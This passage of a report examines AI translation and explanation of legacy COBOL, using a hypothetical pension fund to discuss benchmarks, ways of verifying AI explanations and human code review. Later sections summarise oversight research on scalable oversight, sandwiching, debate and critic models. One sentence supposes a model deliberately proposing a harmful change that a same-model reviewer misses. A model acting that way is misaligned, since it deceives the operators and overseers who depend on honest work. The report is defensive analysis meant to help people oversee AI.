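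The average can also make a translation look worse than it is. If the new program gets every payment right but leaves out a line ending that the bank's software needs, it would score zero on a test that compares whole files, even though a programmer might fix the fault in minutes. So a pass rate of 70% doesn't mean that 30% of payments would be wrong, or that 30% of the work remains.

Most programs can contain an error even when the average test pass rate is very high. If each test had an independent 97.9% chance of passing, a program with 100 tests would pass them all about 12% of the time (0.979<sup>100</sup>). The real chance would be higher, because one fault usually breaks several tests, so failures tend to come in groups.

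The COBOL part of the Vals AI benchmark seems to show the other extreme, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 scoring about 70%. This score is calculated from the leaderboard's combined score. Under the published weights, the command-line programs count three times as much as the COBOL, so the COBOL score is 4 × 69.83 (overall) − 3 × 69.8 (command-line).

| Model | Overall | Command-line programs | COBOL to Java (calculated) |
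|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.83% | 69.8% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.17% | 67.6% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.06% | 60.1% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.89% | 30.3% | 69% |
| Grok 4.5 | 36.60% | 25.5% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17.31% | 10.8% | 37% |

By the same calculation, 25 of the 79 models score within 0.2 points of 70% on COBOL, and none scores above that. The 25 include models that did very badly on the command-line programs. Models of such different ability are unlikely to be equally good at COBOL, so something in the benchmark probably limited their scores to about 70%. Perhaps every model scored zero on three of the ten COBOL collections, because of a faulty test or a requirement that none could meet, and these 25 passed nearly everything in the other seven.

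If that is right, the leading models were better at translating this COBOL than a score of 70% suggests, and their scores no longer showed which was best. It would also mean that Sonnet 5.5 got most of the COBOL translations entirely right, whereas it got nearly all the command-line ones partly right, even though it scored about 70% on both. Vals AI has since replaced the benchmark with version 1.1, which has revised test suites and runs the models in different agent software, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

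These COBOL scores are much higher than Factory's, but not all of the difference is due to progress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores about 69% by this calculation, while Opus 4.6, from the same generation, passed 18.1% of Factory's COBOL tasks. Factory counted whole tasks, whereas Vals AI averaged over tests, and Factory's tasks may also be harder. The rise from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon is better evidence of progress because both models were run on the same tests.

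### Do the models know more than the operators?

Neither Legacy-Bench nor the Vals AI benchmark gives a score for human programmers, so neither can show that models do better than an operator's staff. A fair comparison would give maintenance programmers the same tasks and a realistic amount of time, and grade them with the same hidden tests. It would test newcomers separately from people who have maintained the program for years, who know things that newcomers don't. Someone who had run the payroll for a decade would probably spot a $275 health deduction at once because they know what the health plan costs, while a skilled contractor in their first week might miss it, as the agent did.

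The benchmarks put the model in the contractor's position, working on unfamiliar code. That is a fair comparison for an operator like the pension fund, whose staff don't know much of their own system either. If nobody there could translate the monthly job at all, a model that gets most of it right can work out more than they can, and the knowledge gap is real. But the model can still be wrong quite often, and the staff will catch fewer of its mistakes than more capable staff could.

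Low cost will push operators towards using the models anyway. In the Vals AI tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 3 hours 20 minutes and $46.40 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 65.12% for $6.51. No human team could translate a program at those prices. The fund would also have to pay to find the remaining errors. Neither benchmark measures that cost, which is higher for an operator whose staff don't know the system.

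Operators also have to maintain the translated code. Vals AI rates readability, documentation, file structure and style separately from test results, and found that the models that pass the most tests don't always write the best code. Even if a Java version paid everybody correctly, the fund would still have a legacy problem if nobody there could follow the code.

### What the benchmarks leave out

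Live data is messier than test data. Besides the zeros in place of start dates, the pension file may hold codes for schemes that closed in 1987, and the old program handles all of these records in some particular way. Vals AI's tests use open-source programs and systems it built itself. These are unlikely to have accumulated decades of such oddities, so a translation could pass every test and still fail on live data.

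Mainframe services are mostly missing too. Factory runs its COBOL on ordinary computers with GnuCOBOL, a free compiler, and only approximates IBM's CICS transaction software, its IMS database and the JCL that batch jobs need. *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, which draws on work with more than 400 business customers, warns that AI needs context "that source code alone can't provide". For example, rounding and memory layout can depend on the compiler and the system that runs the program. At the pension fund, where a single missing ROUNDED changes thousands of payments by a penny, a different compiler could matter as much as a translation error.

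The tests also check one program or a small group of programs at a time. They can show that a new version writes the payment file in the right format, if the person who wrote the tests knew the format. The tests don't include the bank's software or the accounts spreadsheet, so they can't reveal that one of them relies on something nobody wrote down.

Old software that controls equipment gets even less attention. Neither benchmark includes control code in Structured Text or connects a model to a real valve or motor. Factory's Fortran tasks cover scientific computing, where small numerical differences can grow over a long calculation. An operator with its own Fortran code may start with no tests, like the European energy company in Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*. Factory says its benchmark also leaves out several older languages, including PL/I and Ada.

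Finally, a translation benchmark treats whatever the old program does as correct. If scheme 47's exemption is a mistake, a translation that corrects it would score lower than one that keeps underpaying those members.

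## How can operators tell whether an AI's explanation of a system is true?

If the pension fund asks a model to explain the paragraph of code that applies the yearly increase, it will get a page of clear prose but have no known correct explanation to compare it with. The fund still has the old program, though, and most of the useful checks rely on running it or analyzing it with other tools.

### False statements, omissions and invented reasons

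An explanation can contain a false statement, for example that pre-1991 pensions rise by 2.5% of the full amount. It can leave something out, such as the exemption for scheme 47. It can also invent a reason, for example that scheme 47's members accepted a higher starting pension in exchange for no increases. That reason might be true, but nothing in the code supports it, so the model is presenting a guess as a finding.

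Omissions are the hardest errors for an uninformed reader to notice. Someone who doubts a false statement can look up the relevant line of code, but when the explanation leaves something out, there is no sentence to check. A programmer who had maintained the pension job for years would expect to see scheme 47 and notice that it was missing, but the explanation would look complete to a newcomer.

Models have the same difficulty when they check text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave model judges transcripts of medical consultations, along with notes that each contained one planted error. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the correct version, where 0.5 is chance. The rate was 0.79–0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50–0.63 when a fact was missing. In another study that Fox and colleagues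 cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, probably because they know what belongs in a note. *AbsenceBench* (2025) also found that models were worse at spotting missing text when there was less of it, which would make gaps in a nearly complete explanation harder for them to catch.

False statements in the explanation may do more damage if the fund stores it and later gives it to another model. *Reversa* (2026), a paper on documenting legacy software, cites a finding by Macke and Doyle that incorrect documentation can harm a model's understanding of code, while missing documentation doesn't necessarily.

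### The Medicare test

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, used to calculate some of its payments with COBOL programs that the government has published. Rosenbaum's *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* describes a test on two of them, a hospice program of 4,692 lines and an outpatient program of 18,835 lines. Rosenbaum's team removed the explanatory comments and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to extract the business rules. The agent used the Opus 4.6 model and analysed each program three times, starting afresh each time.

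The outpatient program's 70-line main payment paragraph decides whether a claim gets paid, caps the patient's share of the cost and handles reversals. None of the three runs extracted any rules from it. The runs extracted between 140 and 226 rules from the whole program. One run may have split rules that another kept together, but even the best run mentioned only 35% of the program's paragraphs by name.

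The run with the most rules also had the most errors, including nine wrong dollar amounts. One limit of $1,288 became $1,300, which is plausible enough that a reader who doesn't check the code could miss the error. The team also audited 280 rules from the best run on the hospice program. Twenty had meaningless descriptions such as "Sum, move, zero", seven had incorrect details such as the wrong year, and 11 left out a condition. If no rule had more than one of these faults, 242 of the 280 (86%) had none.

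One of the missing conditions was that a certain rate applies only to claims with more than zero units of service. The explanation included only the upper limit of 32 units, so a new program built from it would pay for claims with no units.

Rosenbaum is chief technology officer and co-founder of Swimm, which works on understanding legacy software. The article recommends tools that use fixed rules to analyse a program's full structure, but gives no results for such a tool on the same programs. The test also covers only one model, and stronger ones have appeared since. However, the programs are public, so others can check the specific errors.

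Rosenbaum attributes the gaps to the fact that an agent decides what to read next, with no guarantee that it will read everything. Better instructions did not fix this. An operator can instead use ordinary software to list every paragraph, then give the paragraphs to the model one at a time.

### Code locations and complete lists

The fund should first require a code location for every claim. *AgentModernize* (2026) describes a system that records the file and line range for each rule it extracts, and whether the rule is explicit in the code or inferred by the model. A reader who knows some COBOL can then check a claim in a minute or two. Invented reasons also become easier to spot, because the model can cite a line for scheme 47's exemption but none for the contract that supposedly explains it.

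Software can check part of an explanation. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (2026) describes a tool that rejects references to programs, paragraphs or data fields that don't exist. In a trial on 3.4 million lines of a financial company's code, experts judged 93% of a sample of the rules it extracted to be correct. By the paper's count, the tool's analysis had 5,950 errors and a manual analysis had 5,492, but the tool's analysis took about 3,300 hours of work instead of 10,900.

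That is a good result, but the 93% covers only rules the tool produced, and missing rules were among its main failures. An explanation can also cite the right line but describe it incorrectly. In the Medicare test, the rule that lost its lower limit could have cited the right lines.

To find what the explanation omits, the fund needs a complete list of the program's parts. A parser can produce one by using fixed rules to break the code into its grammatical units. For the increase paragraph, the list would contain three WHEN branches and the statement inside each. A short script can then flag every item that no claim in the explanation refers to. This would have shown that the explanation left out the Medicare payment paragraph. The list must include individual conditions, because paragraph names alone would not reveal that it also left out the lower limit.

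Fox and colleagues found that a similar procedure partly helps with medical notes. When a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, the more sensitive of two methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones. That is still poor, but there is no parser for a conversation, so the model had to make the list itself and could miss facts at that stage too. In *AbsenceBench*, models did substantially better when placeholders marked the gaps, and an unexplained item on the parser's list marks a gap in much the same way.

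Rule-based tools can also help a model look for faults. *Beyond Blind Spots* (Fandina, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) studied model judges at IBM that review COBOL programs written by AI. The judges alone found about 45–63% of the errors, and the best reached 74% when a rule-based checker gave it hints. The true shares may be lower, because the total included only errors that either the checker or the judge had found. The hints also narrowed the judges' attention, so that they found only about 45–70% of the problems they had found on their own. An operator should therefore probably run the review both with and without hints.

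### Running the old program

Operators can test a claim about a program's behaviour by using it to predict an output. Suppose an AI explains that a pension fund's program drops fractions of a penny from pre-1991 pensions. The fund can invent a member with such a pension, work out the payment by hand using that rule, and check whether the old program produces the same amount when run on a copy of the system.

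A useful test uses inputs for which the claim and its most likely alternative would produce different results, so the choice of member matters. If PART-B is £400.00, the increase is exactly £10.00, and the result is the same whether the program rounds or cuts off fractions of a penny. If PART-B is £400.30, the increase is £10.0075, and a member on £1,234.56 would get £1,244.56 if the program cuts off the fraction and £1,244.57 if it rounds.

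Nikita and Thiyagarajan (2026), in *LegacyCodeBench*, automate this for 200 public COBOL programs:

1. A model writes documentation for a program.
2. A script picks out testable sentences, such as ones that say how the program calculates a value.
3. The script generates inputs for each claim and runs the original program.
4. It compares the program's output with the claim.

The share of claims that pass makes up half of the score. Documentation with no testable claims gets zero for that half, so vague documentation can't score well. Another 30% of the score depends on how much of a parsed list of rules, data and connections the documentation covers, and 20% on its quality. All five systems tested scored between 89% and 91% on the claims.

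This is encouraging because it suggests that models mostly describe behaviour correctly when they make a specific statement, but the test has gaps. The claims score is the share of a document's claims that are correct, so a document that makes only one claim, and gets it right, could get full marks on that half. The coverage score catches some omissions, but it relies on similarity of wording. Part of the quality score rewards words associated with reasons without checking whether the reasons are true, so an invented reason could slightly raise a model's score.

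Some statements also need mainframe services or other programs that the test doesn't have, so for those it compares the documentation with fixed patterns instead of running the code. There is no score for human experts. The reporting is also a little careless, since Nikita and Thiyagarajan's paper and the project's web page give different numbers of programs for three of the four difficulty levels.

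### Asking again

The fund could also put the same question to several models. If their answers differ on whether the program rounds numbers or cuts off the extra digits, for example, at least one answer is wrong and the fund knows what to test. Agreement is much less useful, because models often make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models each get 10% of their claims wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are right about 81% of the time and both are wrong at most 1% of the time, so about 1% of the claims they agree on are false. If the second model instead repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes, both are right 88% of the time and share a mistake 8% of the time, so about 8% of the claims they agree on are false, which is barely better than the 10% error rate of one model alone.

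Evidence from other subjects suggests that different models' errors overlap heavily. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between more accurate models, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

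Multiple-choice questions offer few ways to be wrong, so errors may overlap less in free-text explanations. But if two explanations both leave out scheme 47, comparing them won't reveal the omission. Models may also have learned COBOL from much the same public programs, since *CoSTAR* cites a figure of only 0.0186% for COBOL's share of the programming-language text in a body of code.

*Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* proposes scoring confidence in COBOL summaries partly by whether different models' summaries agree. Three models summarise the same code, and a judging model compares two of the summaries with the third. The method averages the judge's scores and subtracts a penalty only if the judge finds a disagreement in both comparisons.

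The reported experiment did not test that part. It used summaries from one model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, and combined two other measures. The first was perplexity, which is low when the model found its own wording predictable. The second was a model's rating of how much of the code the summary covered. With both on a scale up to 10, the final score is

confidence = (perplexity score × coverage score) / 10,

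so a summary with 8.5 for perplexity and 4 for coverage gets only 3.4.

Experts accepted 16 of the 17 summaries that scored at least 7, 6 of the 10 in the middle range, and none of the 3 that scored below 4. That makes 30 summaries, although the paper's text says the study used 100. With only 17 in the top group, the true acceptance rate could easily be anywhere from 71% to nearly 100%. The score might help the fund decide which summaries to check first, but the paper's suggestion that high-scoring ones can go into use automatically is premature. The paper acknowledges that a model can be confidently wrong and that the method can't detect errors shared by all the models and the judge.

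Another test is to change the code in ways that don't affect what it does and see whether the AI's answer changes. In *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*, Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025) made about nine equivalent versions of each of 22 COBOL paragraphs by altering spacing, line breaks, comments or names. They had an AI system translate every version into Java and ran a set of checks on the results. About 29% of the changes altered the outcome of at least one check, and renaming data fields had the largest effect. The 29% includes some changes that improved the translation. The study tested translation rather than explanation.

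Renaming can reveal which claims in an explanation depend on names. If the fund changes START-DATE to FIELD-2, a model can no longer tell that the field holds the date a pension began. This would show that this part of the original explanation rested on a name somebody chose decades ago. The explanation could still be right, but the field might instead hold the date the member joined the scheme. The fund could check this against a few members' records.

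### Questions with known answers

Staff at the fund can estimate how reliable a model is on their own system by mixing in questions they can already answer. They might know exactly what last year's rate change did, or have a memo that explains one special case. They could ask the model why that case exists without showing it the memo. A careful answer would be that the code doesn't contain the reason. They could also ask about something the program doesn't do, such as why it pays some members twice in December, to see whether the model makes up a reason.

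Thirty correct answers would be reassuring but not conclusive. A model that gets 10% of such questions wrong would still have about a 4% chance of answering all 30 correctly (0.9<sup>30</sup>). The questions staff can answer are also likely to be easier than the ones they can't, so the score would probably overstate the model's accuracy on the rest.

Staff should choose questions that a record or a run of the program can settle, because expert opinion may not be a reliable standard. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found this when they asked experienced programmers to rate AI-written comments on legacy code (Diggs, Doyle and colleagues, 2024, *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization*). The comments came from four models and covered a health records system in MUMPS, a medical database language from the 1960s, and programs in mainframe assembly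 language.

On the MUMPS code, the best model scored 9.1 out of 10 for factual accuracy, and the reviewers mostly agreed with one another. On the assembly code, the best model scored 6.5 and the original developers' comments scored 7.3, but the reviewers agreed little. Their agreement was 0.22 for accuracy and 0.12 for usefulness, where 1 is perfect agreement. Diggs and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings with automatic measures, such as code complexity and the comments' similarity to the originals, but no correlation was stronger than 0.34.

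MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about automatic measures and recommended close supervision of models on critical systems. MITRE's *IT Modernization Pipeline and Roundtrip Code Conversion* describes software that documents both the old code and its translation. An operator could compare the two, but both sets might leave out the same things if one model wrote them.

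Comments by the original developers are another source of known answers. *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations* (Lei, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used them to test a system of two models on 14 open-source projects. One model explains each paragraph of code, and the other merges those explanations into descriptions of files and then of whole projects. The researchers checked 54 of the paragraph explanations by hand. On a scale from 0 to 1, these averaged 0.995 for being true and 0.773 for including what the developer's comment said.

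Omissions were therefore much more common than false statements in this sample. The researchers used only code whose comments they judged accurate, and that code is probably clearer than most of the pension fund's.

### The reason for scheme 47's exemption

One of Lei and colleagues' projects, zECS, is a caching service, which keeps data ready for other programs to fetch quickly. Their system's explanation did not clearly identify it as one. The project's COBOL files all handle web requests, and the researchers suggest that the code alone may not show what the wider service is for.

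The pension fund would face the same limit with scheme 47. Suppose a model claims that the scheme's members get no increase, whatever their start date, and cites the first WHEN branch. The fund uses a parser to list every other place where the job reads SCHEME-CODE or changes NEW-AMOUNT, in case a later paragraph adds the increase back. Then it runs the whole job on a copy of the system with three invented members, each on £1,234.56 a month.

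| Invented member | New amount if the claim is right | New amount if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme 47, pension began in 2005 | £1,234.56 | £1,265.42, if the usual increase applies |
| Scheme 47, pension began in 1985, PART-B is £400.30 | £1,234.56 | £1,244.56, if the pre-1991 rule takes priority |
| Scheme 46, pension began in 2005 | £1,265.42 | £1,234.56, if the exemption also covers other schemes |

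If all three results match the middle column, the fund has good evidence of what the exemption does. But suppose the model's explanation also includes the claim that a contract fixed these pensions for life. The other possible explanation, a temporary suspension that nobody reversed, would produce the same payments, so running the program can't show which is correct.

The two explanations imply different payment histories. Under a lifetime contract, scheme 47's members should never have had an increase, whereas under a suspension they should have had increases until a particular year. If the fund still has old payment files, it can check them. Finding that the increases stopped in 1994 would count heavily against the lifetime contract, but it wouldn't show whether the fund had the right to stop them. Until somebody finds a document that settles this, the fund should record the purpose of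 the exemption as unknown, even if every model it asks gives the same reason.

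## What can human review catch when the reviewer knows less than the model?

In code review, someone who didn't write a change reads it and then approves it, rejects it or asks for corrections. At the pension fund, the reviewer has to judge the model's rewrite of the increase paragraph, which supposedly leaves every payment unchanged. Suppose it looks like this:

```
APPLY-INCREASE.
    MOVE OLD-AMOUNT TO NEW-AMOUNT BASE-AMOUNT
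    IF START-DATE < 19910401
        MOVE PART-B TO BASE-AMOUNT
    END-IF
    IF SCHEME-CODE NOT = 47
        COMPUTE NEW-AMOUNT ROUNDED = OLD-AMOUNT + (BASE-AMOUNT * 0.025)
    END-IF.
```

This version is one line shorter and replaces two formulas with one, but the new formula wrongly rounds the increase for pre-1991 members instead of cutting off fractions of a penny. A member with £400.30 in PART-B, for example, would get a penny more than before.

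### What a reviewer does

For *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues watched ten experienced reviewers assess 25 changes from their own work queues. In 23 of the reviews, the reviewers began by gathering context, such as the change's purpose and size. They used this context to form an expectation of what the code should look like, then compared the code with that expectation. One reviewer read the title of a change that added a counter, guessed that the author would count events per request and log the total, and found that the code did roughly that.

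People who know a system well can do this quickly. One of the ten, who checked every change to a project, went through the code almost without pausing. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, which analysed 1.5 million review comments at Microsoft, found that the share of a reviewer's comments that were useful rose steeply during their first year at the company.

A reviewer without that knowledge has to base the expectation on something else. In 21 of the 25 reviews, the reviewers used the title and description of the change, which its author normally writes. At the pension fund the model is the author, so the reviewer would be comparing the model's code with the model's own description of it. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) found that reviewers rarely return to context and purpose once they have started on the code, so a mistaken expectation could easily last until they approve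 the change.

The next step, comparing the code with the expectation, depends more on knowing COBOL than on knowing the fund. A reader fluent in COBOL could see that ROUNDED now applies to pre-1991 members, but the change would be easy to miss because the word was already in the old paragraph. A reader who did notice might think the model had fixed an old mistake.

Reviewers also look for side effects, which are where a lack of system knowledge hurts most. If the fund's accounts balance only because the old program cuts off fractions, a reviewer can't learn that from the paragraph. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites an experiment in which reviewers had trouble finding defects that required information from many parts of a program, and some of the information the fund's reviewer needs isn't in the program at all.

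Sonar (2026) points out that the shortage of COBOL experts also means a shortage of people who can review COBOL. A developer who learns the language with an AI's help can start writing it within weeks, but is less likely than an expert to notice the AI's subtle mistakes. Sonar sells code-checking software, so it profits from this argument, but the argument is hard to dispute.

### How many faults reviewers find

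Even skilled reviewers miss a lot in unfamiliar code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience. Developers who worked without AI found a median of half the faults. Many of the faults made the code harder to maintain but didn't make its results wrong, so this figure doesn't directly estimate how many payment errors reviewers would catch.

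In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed a change with two planted defects. Fifty-two found the first defect and 50 found the second. The file's position affected whether people found the first defect, but 73% of participants thought it made no difference. People apparently can't tell very well what they are likely to miss.

Suppose a model proposes 100 changes to an operator's system, 10 of them are faulty, and the reviewer approves all 90 sound ones.

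| Share of faults the reviewer catches | Changes approved | Faulty changes among them | Share of approved changes that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 20% | 98 | 8 | 8.2% |
| 70% | 93 | 3 | 3.2% |

A reviewer who knows the system well might catch 70% of the faults, while one who catches 20% is barely better than approving everything. The paperwork would look the same in both cases because each change would have a reviewer's name on it.

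A strict reviewer can also reject sound changes. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test in which automatic checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of 65 faults planted in scientific code. When its developers tried different models as the reviewer, the models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 faults that reached them and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The models that caught the most faults also rejected the most sound changes.

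At the strict end of both ranges, a reviewer would reject about 62 of the fund's 100 changes, though only 10 of the 100 are faulty. The fund would then have to work out which rejections were justified, and nobody there can do that reliably. After a few months of false alarms, staff would probably start overruling the reviewer.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking, could easily develop at the pension fund. If 90 of every 100 changes are sound, a reviewer who approves every change without reading it will usually be right, and may never hear about an error of a penny a month.

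The experiment by Tufano and colleagues shows how an AI's advice can narrow a person's attention. Some of the developers started from a review written by GPT-4, which had found 42% of the planted faults on average. They kept 89% of the issues it raised but found few other planted faults. In total they identified a median of half the planted faults, the same as the developers who worked alone, and they saved no time. As a group they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for those without help.

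Current models would find far more than GPT-4 did. But a reviewer who looks mainly at the code the AI flags won't find the faults it missed, which are the ones the operator needs a person to find. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code before reading the AI's review. By the same reasoning, the fund's reviewer should write down what they expect the change to do before opening the model's summary.

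Evidence from everyday work is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 11,429 reviews of AI agents' proposals on GitHub, made by 400 repeat reviewers over about seven months of 2025. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell by half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

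Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does. Approval rates for human-written code fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The rise also tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts somewhat against the idea that it only reflected better agents. But the researchers didn't measure code quality, and all four of the main agents were updated that year. If the code improved, reviewers would also have had less to comment on. The study is a reason to worry about habituation, but it doesn't show that reviewers let more faults through.

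Reviewers sound more careful when they describe their own practice. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human one. The survey recorded stated intentions rather than observed reviews. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated proposals in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

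A warning label on AI-written code may not help much. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a suggested revision. Telling them that a human or an AI had written it had no statistically supported effect, but they accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. A model that writes simpler changes could therefore improve review more than a label would.

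Holding reviewers personally responsible may also help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But an accountable reviewer who can't judge the rounding rule may instead check what they do understand, such as spelling and layout.

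### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

In AI safety research, scalable oversight is the study of how weaker judges, such as people or less capable models, can reliably supervise more capable systems. The pension fund's reviewer is a weaker judge in this sense, even though the model is ordinary commercial software and the task is only pension arithmetic.

A sandwiching experiment tests whether an oversight method works. The name refers to the model's position between non-experts, who are less capable than it is at the task, and experts, who can still judge its work.

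1. Non-experts use the model to do something they couldn't do well alone, with help from the method under test.
2. The experts stay out of the way until the non-experts have finished.
3. The experts then grade the outcome.

If the method works, non-experts get results close to what experts would have achieved with the same model. Suppose non-experts catch 20% of faulty changes unaided and 50% with the method, while experts catch 70%. The method has then closed (50 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 60%, of the gap.

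*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an early test by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, in which people working with a model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. It also cites other research finding that the benefit of such teams depends heavily on the task. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a setup closer to software work, in which a non-expert tries to get a model to write the requirements for a program but can't fully state what they want or check the result.

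The pension fund can't run this experiment on the special cases in its own code because nobody is left to grade the results. It could use a result from another pension fund that still has its experts. That would give some evidence about whether the method helps people read COBOL, but little about whether it would uncover a dependency specific to this fund's accounts.

Planting faults is a partial substitute, since whoever plants a fault knows where it is. The fund could take changes it has good reason to think are sound, add 20 faults and see how many its reviewers find. If they found 14, their true catch rate for such faults could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. The bigger weakness is that people can plant only the faults they can think of. Nobody at the fund would think of a fault that breaks the accounts through a fraction of a penny unless they already knew about the dependency.

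Another approach is to combine people who each know part of the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses complementary labels, which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. An accountant may not know what a field in the pension file holds, but may be able to rule out a tax code. Suppose a model answers questions with four options each, and for every question a specialist rules out one of the three wrong options at random. A wrong answer will match the ruled-out option a third of the time. If 5% of all the model's answers match, about 15% of all its answers are probably wrong.

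In practice the specialist would rule out the options that are obviously wrong to them, which a good model would rarely choose, so the estimate would be too optimistic. The method also needs at least one person who can rule something out, and even that might be difficult when the question is why scheme 47 is exempt.

### Debate and critic models

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that recognising a good objection is easier than finding one. A reviewer who would have missed the word ROUNDED might understand at once if a second model pointed to it.

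*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about a story they couldn't read. Two models that could read it argued for different answers and supported their arguments with quotations that software had verified. The human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Debate also raised the accuracy of model judges from 48% to 76%.

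In a debate about whether the rewrite preserves every payment the fund makes, one model could cite the changed line in a verified quotation and name a member whose payment would differ. The reviewer could then run both versions for that member and see a difference of a penny without understanding the COBOL. Debate could therefore work well for questions about behaviour if one of the models has found the fault.

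In a debate about why scheme 47 gets no increase, though, neither model could quote a document that settles the question. The judge would have to choose the more persuasive explanation, and might become more confident without having any more evidence.

Critic models are a simpler approach in which one model looks for faults in another's work and a person reads the criticism. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code. People preferred the critic's comments to human ones 63% of the time for naturally occurring faults in model-written code. People working with a critic found about as many faults as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. Here too, the researchers could measure success because they had people who could tell whether a fault was real.

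More recent tests suggest that reviewers should read the critic's comments as well as its verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models plausible but wrong code changes to review. At high effort, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong changes, and in 16 of those cases its review named the defect. The study did not establish why, but the model may have treated the behaviour in question as not required by the instructions. In those cases, an approver at the fund who saw only "approved" would miss the model's warning.

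As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar oversight protocol in production, although research had made progress in limited settings. Ordinary AI code review is common. An operator can try either method on its own code, but it can't assume that a published success rate applies to a system for which nobody can grade the answers.

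### Independence between reviewers

Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of faults. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults, or an average of 0.4 of the 10 faulty changes in the earlier example. If they miss exactly the same faults, both will still miss 20%, or an average of 2 of the 10.

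The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since different models often make the same mistakes. Shared errors seem especially likely where the right answer depends on a convention that isn't in the code. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewed a function that used the wrong interpolation method to estimate an interest rate between known points. In all five runs, the AI raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the function correct.

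A follow-up with four models from three families found detection rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the subject was. The test used only five short functions, so the exact rates don't mean much. But if repeated reviews can miss an error involving a standard finance convention, they could certainly miss one involving a rule that exists only at one pension fund.

Fandina and colleagues found similar weaknesses in COBOL. Experts at IBM examined faults that the company's AI judges tended to miss. These included restart logic that used the wrong control block and calls to other programs with no check on whether they had worked. Many were omissions. If the pension job had such a fault, a second AI reviewer could well miss it for the same reason as the first, and the fund might not find it until a run failed after 3 million payments.

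A human reviewer can be useful even with a low catch rate. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 8 of the 10 faulty changes. A second AI that catches the same 8 adds nothing. A person in the pensions office might catch only 2 of the 10, but if those are the 2 that the AI missed, no faulty change gets through. This is a best case, but it shows why the fund may gain more from a reviewer who answers members' letters and knows which payments provoke complaints than from another reader of the code.

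Giving AI reviewers different instructions can also make them less alike. One could receive the old and new code without the summary and list every difference in behaviour, while another could search for other programs that read the changed fields. The operator should measure whether this helps, for instance by planting faults, because reviewers with different prompts can still make the same errors. If a model deliberately proposed a harmful change, an AI reviewer based on the same model would be a poor safeguard.

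### IBM's evaluation of COBOL translation

IBM combines AI judges with checks that work in a completely different way. Froimovich, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation*, describe how the company evaluates a tool that translates COBOL into Java one paragraph at a time. The evaluation has several layers:

- Simple checks confirm that the Java is readable as Java and isn't empty or endlessly repetitive.
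- Rule-based checks compare particular elements. Every data field that the COBOL reads or changes should have a counterpart that the Java also reads or changes, and calls to databases and other mainframe services should match one by one.
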